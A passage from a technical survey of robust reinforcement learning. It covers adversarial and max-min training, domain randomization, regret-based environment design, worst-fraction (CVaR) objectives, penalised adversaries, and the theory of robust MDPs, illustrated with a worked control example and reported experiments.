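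Kim and Sreenath did not compare RAPO with M2TD3. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its method against M2TD3 and randomization on simulated robots with altered physics, and reports better returns than both in most environments. Nobody seems to have run all three newer methods with the same base algorithm and uncertainty set, so it is hard to say which is best.

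### Instability

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) argues that when a task is hard to stabilise, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a good policy. It warns that this imbalance can destabilise the system, bias the training data and even reduce the policy's robustness, so it requires stability during training.

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), traced the problem in a setting simple enough to calculate. The state follows

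x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the policy's control and w the adversary's disturbance. The policy tries to minimise the sum over time of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. Both use linear rules, u = −K·x and w = −L·x.

They first started from K = −4.6, which is stable without a disturbance and shrinks the state to 63% of its size at every step. The adversary has no best response to this policy, because a stronger disturbance always increases the adversary's objective, even after the penalty. Training the adversary therefore makes the system unstable. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) describes the same danger in a related problem when the penalty is too low.

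Starting from K = −6.6 fixes this, and the adversary settles at L = −2.56. But if the policy then trains for long enough against that fixed adversary, the system still becomes unstable. With L fixed, w² is 6.56x², so the penalty on the adversary subtracts 13.6x² from the policy's cost at each step, while the state adds only x². The policy's total cost per step is (1 + K² − 13.6)·x², which is negative once K is between −3.55 and 3.55. From there, the policy exploits the penalty instead of controlling the system. Letting the state grow lowers its cost, which falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the state stops shrinking.

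Their remedy is a double loop that trains the adversary to its best response against the current policy, takes one small policy step, and repeats. They prove that this reaches the optimal robust controller and keeps the system stable throughout, if the first policy can already withstand its worst disturbance and the steps are small enough. The small-step column in the first table of this section uses the same procedure. Abdullah and colleagues' method also takes many adversary steps for each policy update, but the proof doesn't cover it because it uses a neural network and noisy gradients.

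An untrained policy may be unable to control the system even within a bounded uncertainty set. In the worked example, the return of a policy that does nothing (k = 0) diverges for every c above 1.054. A policy has to learn basic control before it can learn anything from the worst case, which is one reason to start at the nominal parameters and introduce the adversary gradually. ARPL needed such a curriculum for its policies to converge.

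### Over-caution and the price of robustness

A robust policy usually performs worse under nominal conditions than a policy trained only for them. In the worked example, k = 1.2 scores −1.037 at the nominal c = 1, while k = 1 scores −1. At c = 1.5, however, k = 1.2 scores −1.088 and k = 1 scores −1.290. If c could only be 1 or 1.5, k = 1.2 would have the better expected return once the probability of c = 1.5 exceeded about 16%. The loss under nominal conditions also depends on where the nominal value lies in the set of possible values. If c could range from 0.7 to 1.3, the most robust gain would be k = 1, and there would be no loss at c = 1.

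For neural networks, the loss in average return can be much larger. On the one-parameter HalfCheetah task, M2TD3's average return was 34% below randomization's, and its worst-case return was no better. But the trade-off between average and worst-case return varies by task. On the two-parameter Hopper task, M2TD3 did better than randomization on both measures.

Giving the adversary too much freedom lowers performance. Tanabe and colleagues adapted M3DDPG, a method for several competing agents, to this problem and compared it with the DDPG version of M2TD3. M3DDPG trains its critic as if the adversary could pick a new worst c at every step, while M2TD3 keeps c constant. M3DDPG had the lower worst-case return in 17 of the 19 tasks, and on the one-parameter HalfCheetah task it scored −130, compared with 2,240 for the M2TD3 version. The tests also kept c constant, so M3DDPG had trained against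 step-by-step changes that the tests did not include.

One remedy is a weaker adversary. Tanabe and colleagues tested a softened version of M2TD3 that also takes average performance into account. Its worst case was better than the original's in 9 of the 19 tasks and worse in 10, so softening did little harm to worst-case performance. In RAPO, the adversary's strength depends on ε, the KL budget for the pessimistic targets. Kim and Sreenath prove that, for a given policy, the gap between its nominal and robust values grows at most in proportion to √ε when ε is small, so quadrupling a small budget at most doubles the bound on that gap.

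### Forgetting

Training at the current worst c does not protect performance at other values. After the first round of full retraining in the worked example, the policy k = 1.5 is perfect at c = 1.5 but scores −1.479 at c = 0.9, where the original policy scored −1.009. Tanabe and colleagues describe the same risk for M2TD3 with one candidate, where the policy may become robust around that candidate and perform poorly everywhere else.

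Their pendulum test is consistent with this. Going from ten candidates to one lowered the worst-case return, and also lowered the average return over all pole masses from 989 to 810. But a single candidate is also more likely to miss the true worst mass, which could lower returns too, so the test can't distinguish forgetting from a poor search.

Kim and Sreenath came closer to observing it by plotting the critic's value estimates for the walking robot over the whole range of each parameter throughout training. With reweighting, the lowest values rose steadily across the range, while values at the extremes stayed low with equal weights. These are estimates rather than measured returns, and they can be wrong where the critic has little data.

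One safeguard that takes little compute is to save every c the adversary finds and test each new version of the policy on all of them and on the nominal value. The version to keep is the one with the highest worst-case return across these tests, even if it is not the latest. In the full-retraining example, this test would show after two rounds that the original policy, k = 1, was still the most robust so far.

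## Alternatives to training against the single worst case

Max-min training does not account for how likely each parameter value is. Suppose that in the worked example c is 0.9 on nine machines out of ten and 1.5 on the tenth. The max-min policy still has k = 1.2 and scores −1.088 on every machine. The policy with the best average return has k ≈ 0.99. It scores −1.008 on the nine common machines and about −1.30 on the rare one, an average of −1.037. This policy is better if only total output matters, but the max-min policy is better if one badly controlled machine could injure someone.

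### Averaging over the parameters

Domain randomization trains for this average by drawing c from a chosen distribution before each episode. It needs no adversary and no derivatives with respect to c. In some of Tanabe and colleagues' tasks, it achieved better worst-case performance than M2TD3.

The result depends on the distribution as well as the range. For example, uniform draws between 0.9 and 1.5 lead to k = 1.2, not 0.99. Independent draws, like random search, rarely produce extreme combinations of many parameters.

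The distribution can also change during training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes automatic domain randomization, which repeatedly fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range, measures the policy's performance there, and widens or narrows the range depending on the result. The policy is still trained for average performance within those ranges.

### Active domain randomization

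Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, kept fixed ranges but replaced the uniform draws with a learned sampler that looks for difficult values. The method, which Chapman and colleagues cited in their untested suggestion, treats the simulator as a black box and uses no gradients with respect to its parameters. It works as follows:

1. A group of 10 or 15 samplers each propose a parameter setting.
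2. The policy runs in every proposed environment and in a reference environment with the nominal parameters.
3. A classifier learns to tell from a single transition (state, action and next state) whether it came from the reference environment or a proposed one.
4. Each sampler earns more reward the more confidently the classifier recognises its environment as a changed one. An extra term pushes the samplers apart, so that they don't all propose the same setting.
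5. The policy trains only in the proposed environments, on the task's ordinary reward.

Mehta and colleagues expect classification to get harder as the policy improves in the proposed environments, which would lead the samplers to propose different ones. But, as with Yu and colleagues' attack, a large difference in behaviour need not mean a lower return. In the worked example, a good classifier can recognise a changed c from one transition, however well the policy performs under that change. A follow-up, *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020), describes the reference environment as generally easier, and the method makes most sense when that is true.

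The clearest result came from a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength could vary from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weak engines make landing harder. The samplers drew engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy performed well with them, and finally moved to weak ones. The resulting policy performed almost as well as one trained on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11, while a policy trained with uniform draws failed with weak engines.

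In a second task, a simulated arm pushed a puck. Training varied the puck's friction and damping between 0.67 and 1 times their defaults, and the tests went down to 0.5, where the puck slides further. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one test region. Mehta and colleagues also transferred five policies per method to two real robot arms without further training. They ran 125 trials per method at each setting of motor torque or puck friction. Active sampling roughly matched or beat uniform sampling, and its results varied less.

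These experiments were an early sign that the choice of training parameters matters, but they compared the method with uniform sampling, not with an adversary that lowers the return. They also exposed a weakness that the method shares with max-min training. When Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength go down to 6, the samplers concentrated on values below about 8, where landing is almost impossible, and the policies became useless. Raising the lower limit to 8 solved the problem. The distribution of samples had at least revealed which part of the range caused the failure before anyone tried the policy on a robot.

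### Regret and impossible environments

Regret avoids this problem without requiring a hand-adjusted range. The regret of a policy at c is the best return any policy could achieve there minus the policy's own return. If no policy can succeed at c, the two returns are equal and the regret is zero.

Suppose the uncertainty set of the worked example contains c = 0.9, c = 1.5 and a case with c = 1 and a dead motor, in which actions have no effect. For the policy with k = 1, we get:

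| Environment | Policy's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | −1.009 | −1.000 | 0.009 |
| c = 1.5 | −1.290 | −1.000 | 0.290 |
| Dead motor | −10.000 | −10.000 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the return picks the dead motor, where changing the gain k has no effect, so the policy learns nothing. An adversary that maximises regret picks c = 1.5. Minimising the largest regret over all three cases gives k = 1.2, the same as max-min training without the dead motor.

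Schott and colleagues' reward-preserving attacks, described earlier, have a similar purpose, but they limit the adversary's strength and leave its goal unchanged. Using regret changes the goal, which is not always desirable. Suppose a heavy robot scores 100 out of a possible 110 and a light one scores 900 out of a possible 1,000. Training on regret would focus on the light robot, which is 100 below its best rather than 10, even though the heavy robot's return is much lower. If a low return means danger, max-min training has the better objective.

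The best possible return in a large task is unknown, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second policy. Their method, PAIRED, trains an adversary together with two policies, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary proposes an environment, and both policies act in it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The protagonist learns to lower this difference, and the adversary and the antagonist learn to raise it.

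The estimate also produces a curriculum. If faster solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest on easy tasks, so the adversary gains most from the easiest environment that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as they can to the protagonist, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training may not reach an equilibrium, however. They also study tasks with clear success and failure, where the gap between the two outcomes is larger than the variation within either. For these tasks, they prove that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, minimising worst-case regret selects such a policy. Max-min training and randomization do not guarantee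 this.

Most of the PAIRED experiments used mazes, with the positions of the walls, goal and agent as the parameters. Each policy was tested 50 times per test maze. PAIRED policies succeeded in 40% of trials in one hard maze and 18% in another. Max-min policies succeeded in 10% and 0%, and policies trained on randomized mazes never solved either one.

In an experiment closer to physical parameters, the adversary added torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The limit on these torques rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the max-min adversary, which minimised the return, drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the policy trained with it coped better with changed mass and friction afterwards. Dennis and colleagues deliberately left the max-min adversary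 unrestrained after the 300 iterations, so the result shows the danger of an oversized uncertainty set, but we can't infer from it which method is better with a sensible one.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

PAIRED depends on a good antagonist. Suppose that in the worked example the protagonist has k = 1 and the antagonist has k = 0.9. At c = 1.5, the antagonist scores −1.479 and the protagonist scores −1.290, so the estimated regret is negative. At c = 0.9, the estimated regret is +0.009. The adversary therefore chooses c = 0.9, where the protagonist is already almost perfect, even though the protagonist's true regret is 32 times as large at c = 1.5.

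Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, saw a failure of this kind in a car-racing task. PAIRED often exploited differences between its two policies and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Their alternative, robust prioritized level replay, has no trained adversary:

1. Draw a random environment, run the policy in it, estimate its regret, and do not update the policy.
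2. Keep the environments with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. In other episodes, draw an environment from the store, train on it, and update its estimate.

One estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in an environment minus the critic's current prediction. It needs no second policy, but it is too low in environments where the agent has never done well. Estimates also go out of date as the policy changes. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a replay rule that considers both the size and age of each estimate.

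Training on the random environments as well as the regret-maximising ones weakens the guarantee. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a fraction p of training uses regret-maximising environments and the rest uses random ones, then at equilibrium the policy's worst regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. This bound is zero only if the policy never trains on the random environments. With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 at p = 0.95 and 1 at p = 0.5, where it is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1.

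In tests on mazes and race tracks designed by people, policies trained with replay generalised better than those trained without it. Combining the two methods, by storing and replaying environments from PAIRED's adversary, restored the complexity of the tracks. For masses and friction coefficients, the store would hold parameter vectors, so this version is easy to try. However, the published evidence comes from maze and track layouts, and the store can hold only what the random draws find.

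### Training on the worst fraction of outcomes

Another compromise is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, a quantity that finance calls the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1 this is domain randomization, and as ε approaches zero it approaches max-min training. For the machines at the start of this section, the best gains are:

| Outcomes used | Best k | Average return | Return at c = 1.5 |
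|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | −1.037 | −1.300 |
| Worst 50% | 1.06 | −1.042 | −1.215 |
| Worst 20% or less | 1.20 | −1.088 | −1.088 |

The worst half contains all the machines with c = 1.5, so their weight rises from 10% to 20%. In this example, that recovers 40% of the difference at c = 1.5 with a tenth of the loss in average return.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a simple algorithm. In each iteration they drew 240 parameter settings, ran one episode in each, and updated the policy using only the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns, or 24 episodes when ε = 0.1. The method needs no gradient with respect to c and no search, but it discards most of its data. Because it ranks single episodes, it can also select one with an easy mass and an unlucky start over one with a hard mass and an ordinary start.

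Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used small values of ε from the beginning. They suggest that punishing bad episodes so heavily prevents the exploration needed to find good ones. To avoid this, they trained on all episodes for the first 100 iterations and on only the worst fraction ε for the next 100.

The policies were tested on a simulated hopping robot over a grid of torso masses, ground frictions, joint dampings and inertias. The last row of the table is for a policy trained only at the mean parameters.

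| Episodes used | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |
| All, mean parameters only | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. The gain at the 5th percentile was much smaller, and training on the worst half gave poorer results than training on all episodes on every measure, so ε needs tuning. Varying the parameters at all accounted for most of the improvement over the last row. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not report the lowest return on the grid, so the table doesn't show how these policies compare with max-min ones in the true worst case.

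Rajeswaran and colleagues ran two further tests in which the assumptions about the parameters were wrong. In the first, a policy trained with varied friction, damping and inertia but a constant torso mass still handled a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass also varied. In the second, the true mass and friction were very unlikely under the training distribution. They ran the policy in the target environment, used the data to update the distribution, and retrained. The robot could hop without falling after 5 target episodes and performed well after 11. Learning from scratch in the target environment would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. A max-min adversary has no such distribution to update, although new data could shrink its uncertainty set.

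*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* trains for the same objective without varying any physical parameters. It uses the fact that the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes equals the lowest average an adversary can produce by reweighting episodes, if it can multiply each episode's probability by at most 1/α (ten when α = 0.1).

A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data in many small steps, learns to generate whole episodes, and a second network predicts their returns. At each denoising step, the method shifts the states of the partly denoised episode down the gradient of the predicted return. Together, the shifts may multiply a probability by at most 1/α. The method divides this limit equally among the steps, so with α = 0.1 and 100 steps, each shift may raise a probability by at most 2.3%. The policy then trains on the generated episodes.

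At the nominal parameters, the method scored 3,280 on the hopping robot, compared with 2,316 for randomization and 362 for M2TD3. The M2TD3 score is suspiciously low, since Tanabe and colleagues reported an average of 2,510 for it on a hopping robot with two varying parameters. The three methods also used different base algorithms. Comparing the method with PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it extends, is more informative because PolyGRAD lacks the adversarial shift. PolyGRAD scored slightly higher at the nominal parameters (3,347), but its score fell more when the physics changed.

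The advantage shrank under some extreme changes. The paper suggests that the generated episodes remain plausible under the training physics, so they rarely resemble episodes from a world with very different physics. An engineer who knows that the load may double can include that in an uncertainty set, but this method has no direct way to use that knowledge.

### Charging the adversary for each change

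Penalised distributional training starts with ordinary random draws of the parameters and lets an adversary move each one for a price. For a draw ĉ, the adversary looks for the c that minimises

J(π, c) + λ·(distance from ĉ to c)².

A large λ keeps the parameters near the original draws, as in domain randomization, while a small λ lets the adversary move them almost freely, as in max-min training. Averaged over the draws, the penalized problem is equivalent to letting the adversary choose any distribution of parameters, with a penalty of λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the original distribution.

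The usual method takes gradient steps from each draw separately, so it can get stuck in the same way as the earlier search against a fixed policy. In the worked example with k = 1, λ = 1 and c between 0.9 and 1.5, a draw at 1.2 reaches 1.5, but a draw at 1.0 does not move. Moving that draw to 1.5 would also help the adversary, because it would lower the return by 0.290, which is more than the penalty of 0.25.

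Raising λ above about 3.2 removes such traps over this range. But then the draw at 1.2 moves only to about 1.3 and the one at 1.0 should stay where it is, so the adversary is much weaker. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that this problem is general for neural networks, because a penalty large enough to make the search easy allows almost no perturbation.

With two or more parameters, separate searches can also waste the budget. In one of their examples, two draws start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and end at (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), respectively. The squared distances add up to 36.6. Exchanging the end points would reduce this total to 28.0 and do the same damage, because the set of final parameters would not change. They call a set of moves cyclically monotone if no such exchange can reduce this total, and they prove that the best adversary's moves always have this property.

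Their first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient steps with reassignment. After each round of steps, every draw takes whichever end point in the batch gives the adversary the best result after the charge, and several draws may take the same one. In the worked example, the draw at 1.0 would take 1.5, the end point reached from 1.2. With 64 draws, each reassignment compares 4,096 pairs but needs only 64 returns, because only the charge depends on where a draw started.

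Their second remedy trains a network to map each draw to its new value. The gradient of a convex function is always cyclically monotone, so they build a network whose output is convex in its input and use the gradient of that output as the map. This rules out wasteful exchanges from the start. With one parameter, it means that the moved draws stay in their original order. Unlike reassignment, the map also applies to draws outside the current batch.

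The quality of the adversary limits the quality of the policy. If the loss is convex in the policy's parameters, then after H updates the averaged policy is within

L·D/√H + (average error of the adversary)

of the best penalised objective. L bounds the loss's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, D is the distance from the first policy to the best one, and the adversary's error is the amount by which it falls short of its own optimum. If L·D = 10, then 10,000 updates reduce the first term to 0.1. But if the adversary's average error is 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.5, however long training lasts. Wasted distance feeds directly into this error, which is at least λ times the average squared distance that an exchange would save. A neural-network policy does not have a convex loss, so for the experiments below the bound is only a guide.

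### The cart-pole experiment

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both remedies on a cart that is pushed left or right to balance a pole. The pole's mass ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 and its half-length from 0.25 to 0.75, and they scaled each by the width of its range. The return is the number of steps before the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, up to 1,000.

As with the falling robot earlier, this return changes only in jumps, and here the action is also one of just two pushes. To obtain a gradient, they made two substitutions:

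- The simulator still applies a full push left or right, but the derivative treats the force as a smooth mixture of the two, weighted by the policy's preferences.
- In place of a reward that drops from 1 to 0 at failure, each step has a survival score that falls smoothly as the cart or pole approaches its limit. The smoothed return adds up the running product of these scores.

The resulting gradient is biased with respect to the real return. If the pole's limit is the usual 12 degrees, even a perfectly upright pole has a survival score of only 0.985 with these settings, so the running product of the scores halves about every 46 steps. The adversary would then mostly search for parameters that cause trouble early in an episode.

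The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 test episodes for λ = 1. The original environment lies at the centre of the training range, and the three harder ones lie outside it. Gravity did not vary in training.

| Training | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws only | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Unconstrained network as adversary | 228 | 215 | 193 | 193 |
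| Separate gradient ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| Gradient ascent with reassignment | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Convex-potential map | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The convex map did best and reassignment second best in every environment, and the ranking was the same at λ = 0.1 and 0.5. The second and last rows are the most useful to compare because their adversary networks had the same depth and width. The constraint on the map therefore seems to matter more than using a network as the adversary.

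However, part of the advantage may come from faster learning rather than robustness, because the policies were probably undertrained. In the original environment, the policy trained on random draws kept the pole up for only 186 of 1,000 steps, although cart-pole is an easy task that standard algorithms usually master. The reported standard errors are below 9 steps, but they cover differences between test episodes, not between training runs. The experiment also didn't include M2TD3 or any other method built for max-min reinforcement learning.

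### Adding pessimism at decision time

All these methods require information about the uncertainty before training ends. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) instead makes a trained agent more cautious while it acts, without retraining any network. The agent must already have a learned dynamics model, a policy and a value function, all trained at the nominal parameters.

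At every real step, the agent plans by starting from the actions its policy suggests, simulating variations of them with the learned model, and keeping the ones with the highest predicted return. After each simulated step, one to three projected gradient steps shift the predicted next state within a ball of fixed radius to lower its value. The agent therefore picks actions whose predicted return stays high even when the next states are slightly worse than the model predicts.

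Moving the states can take the model into regions where it has no data. Herremans and colleagues train several models and stop a simulated sequence when the models' predictions differ too much. On a simulated reaching arm, planning without this safeguard did worse than not planning.

They tested five trained agents on the arm and five on a hopping robot, with 20 episodes per agent at each setting. They changed the arm's damping and gear ratio and the hopper's torso mass and friction, one at a time and together. Pessimistic planning reduced the loss of return in every case, though they report these gains only as curves. Planning without pessimism often did not help the hopper, but it accounted for a good part of the improvement on the arm.

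In the worked example, all of the improvement comes from planning, and pessimism has no effect. An agent with k = 0.5 and a model that assumes c = 1 would look one step ahead and choose a = −s, which brings the predicted next state to zero. This is the best action for any radius of the ball, so the agent behaves as if k = 1, and its return at c = 1.5 improves from −10 to −1.290. It does not reach the more robust k = 1.2, because a symmetrical ball around the next state can't represent that c may rise by 0.5 but fall by only 0.1.

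The ball's radius is easy to get wrong. For the hopper, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked similarly well, but performance dropped at 0.12. Longer simulations improved robustness up to about 70 steps, after which errors in the learned model outweighed the benefit. Herremans and colleagues tuned these settings by hand until robustness stopped improving, which requires some examples of changed environments to test on.

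The method has no formal guarantee for simulations of more than one step, because the adversary lowers the value that the agent learned under nominal conditions rather than its value under adversarial conditions. The planning is also slow. Each decision took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds for the arm and 0.09 to 0.15 seconds for the hopper. These times were measured on powerful graphics cards, with simulations half as long as those chosen for the hopper's experiments. The simulated hopper needs a new action every 0.008 seconds, so a real robot with the same timing would need decisions at least eleven times as fast.

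## What can be guaranteed

Tests measure a policy's performance only at the parameter values tried. A guarantee must also cover the untested values in the uncertainty set, which requires assumptions about how the environment depends on its parameters.

### Robust dynamic programming

The strongest results apply to problems with finitely many states and actions and a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary chooses the transition law separately for each state and action. For these problems Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, extended the Bellman equation to give the best achievable worst-case return from each state:

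V(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a), of E[ r + γV(s′) ].

Here U(s, a) is the set of transition laws allowed for state s and action a, and p is the law from which the environment draws s′. For a fixed policy, the policy's action replaces the maximum over actions.

Repeated substitution solves this robust Bellman equation. It starts from any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their right-hand sides for one action and one transition law differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and only the discounted average of V(s′) changes. Taking the minimum over transition laws and then the maximum over actions can't increase this bound. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds leave less than 1% of the initial error.

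The best policy for such a set needs neither memory nor randomness. If the adversary can choose separately for each state but not for each action, Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may have to randomise, and may also need memory if the set is not convex. Researchers are still working out how fast the algorithms are. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves strongly polynomial bounds for policy iteration, a method related to the one above, when the set limits either the total or the largest change in the transition probabilities.

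The worked example has infinitely many states, but we can solve its equation by hand. For the policy with k = 1 and c between 0.9 and 1.5, it reads

V(s) = −s² + γ · min over c of V((c − 1)·s).

Starting from V = 0, successive rounds give −s², −1.225s², −1.276s² and −1.287s², approaching −1.290s². This limit matches the worst case for a constant c because c = 1.5 lowers the value most in every state.

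### When one parameter acts in several states

The contraction argument above does not require rectangularity. Grand-Clément points out that the equation has a unique solution for any closed uncertainty set, so the algorithm always converges. But he proves that it converges to the worst-case return for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set, once extended to include all mixtures of its laws, is rectangular between states.

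A physical parameter such as mass usually breaks this condition because it has the same value in every state. The condition can still hold for a parameter that acts in only one state, such as the slipperiness of a single cell in a grid world.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows the effect on the policy. An agent starts in state A or B with equal probability and makes one decision. The sensible action in A earns 1 − p on average. In B, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2p − 1. The adversary picks a single p between 0 and 1 for both states.

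The robust Bellman equation treats the two states separately, with p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B. It recommends the safe action in B and guarantees an average of 0. But if the agent takes the risky action in B half the time, it earns p − ½ there, and its average over both states is

½(1 − p) + ½(p − ½) = ¼

for every p. A low p hurts in B but helps in A by the same amount, so the gamble works as insurance. The value from the robust Bellman equation is still a safe lower bound, but the recommended policy is not the most robust one.

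### Why the general problem is hard

In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy's worst case is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time could also be used to solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

Grand-Clément gives a proof based on one of them, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route along a given network of roads can visit every town exactly once and return to its start. In the proof, each town is a state, the policy has no choice of action, and the reward is 1 whenever the system is in the starting town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in each town must also add up to 1. It does the most harm by keeping the system away from the start for as long as possible. With n towns, the return can't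 fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that value only if a complete tour exists. For ten towns and γ = 0.9, checking whether the worst-case return is 1.535 therefore shows whether there is a tour. The set of probabilities the adversary can choose from isn't rectangular, because the condition on arrivals links the choices in different towns.

Finding a robust policy can be hard even when the uncertainty set is very simple. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states may deviate from their nominal behaviour, and proves that finding a robust policy is NP-hard even if each state's possible parameters form a line segment. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that with only two possible transition laws, finding the best randomised policy based on the current state and time is NP-hard, although evaluating a given policy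 takes only two calculations.

These theorems describe how difficulty grows in the worst instances, so a thorough search over only two parameters, such as a mass and a friction coefficient, may still be feasible. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) analyses a search that adds random noise to projected gradient steps. Li, Kuhn and Sutter prove that the search's expected result comes within any chosen distance of the worst case, but their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

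They also give a faster search, whose number of steps grows only with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance at which it stops. Its result can miss the worst case by up to

D·(2ε + δ).

δ measures how much more damage the adversary could do, to first order, if it chose separately in each state. D is the largest ratio between a state's visit frequencies under two transition laws. If D = 3, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the search can miss the worst case by up to 0.66, and running it longer never brings this bound below 0.6. For a rectangular set, δ is zero and a long enough search finds the true worst case. Both results assume finitely many states. The noisy search also requires transition probabilities to be linear in the parameters, which is true when the parameter is a slip probability but rarely when it is a mass.

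### Convergence of robust policy gradients

Max-min training usually improves a policy in small gradient steps. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, proved that this can reach the most robust policy. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Find a transition law whose return is within a tolerance of the current policy's worst case.
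2. Take one policy-gradient step under that law.
3. Multiply the tolerance by γ or less.

The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

The proof is difficult because the worst-case return has kinks where the worst transition law switches, and it could in principle have poor local optima. Wang and colleagues smooth the kinks slightly and show that the policy is nearly optimal wherever the smoothed function is nearly flat.

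The result is of little use for predicting practical training times. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1% of the largest possible cost, their formula gives more than 10²⁴ rounds, even with the most favourable constants. The formula is extremely pessimistic, since in their experiments on small random problems the error shrank towards zero on an ordinary desktop computer.

The theorem also assumes a procedure that can carry out step 1, usually called a worst-case oracle. For convex rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues provide one, a gradient search whose number of steps grows as 1/ε². *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the worst parameters for some rectangular sets can be computed with a formula. For other sets, step 1 can be NP-hard. Like the earlier bound with an imperfect adversary, the theorem takes the quality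 of the search as given.

*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* extends the result to softmax policies, which turn arbitrary scores into action probabilities as neural networks do, but it still assumes an oracle. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends it to continuous time, with a weaker bound for sets that are far from rectangular. Li, Kuhn and Sutter object that the 2022 proof implicitly assumes that each policy has only finitely many worst-case laws, an assumption that is hard to check.

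*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows with counterexamples that a nearly flat worst-case return does not always imply a nearly optimal policy. In one construction, the worst transition law switches after every update, and with a small learning rate the policy keeps oscillating around the same point. Convergence therefore depends on conditions that practitioners would have to check for each problem.

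Safety limits add another complication. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can enforce a limit, such as one on energy use, by giving the policy a suitable penalty for exceeding it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-state problem with uncertain transitions in which this method fails. Whatever the size of the penalty, the best score in the penalized problem is higher than any permitted policy can achieve in the original. The paper's own algorithm uses no penalties and matches the best possible convergence rate for problems without uncertainty, but only if the uncertainty set is small and accurate worst-case evaluations are available.

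### Why neural networks fall outside the proofs

The policy in the 2022 theorem is a table with a separate probability for every state and action, so it can improve in one state without getting worse in another. A neural network uses the same weights in all states, so a flat spot may mean only that improvements in some states cancel losses in others. *ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) also notes that existing analyses are mostly restricted to such tables.

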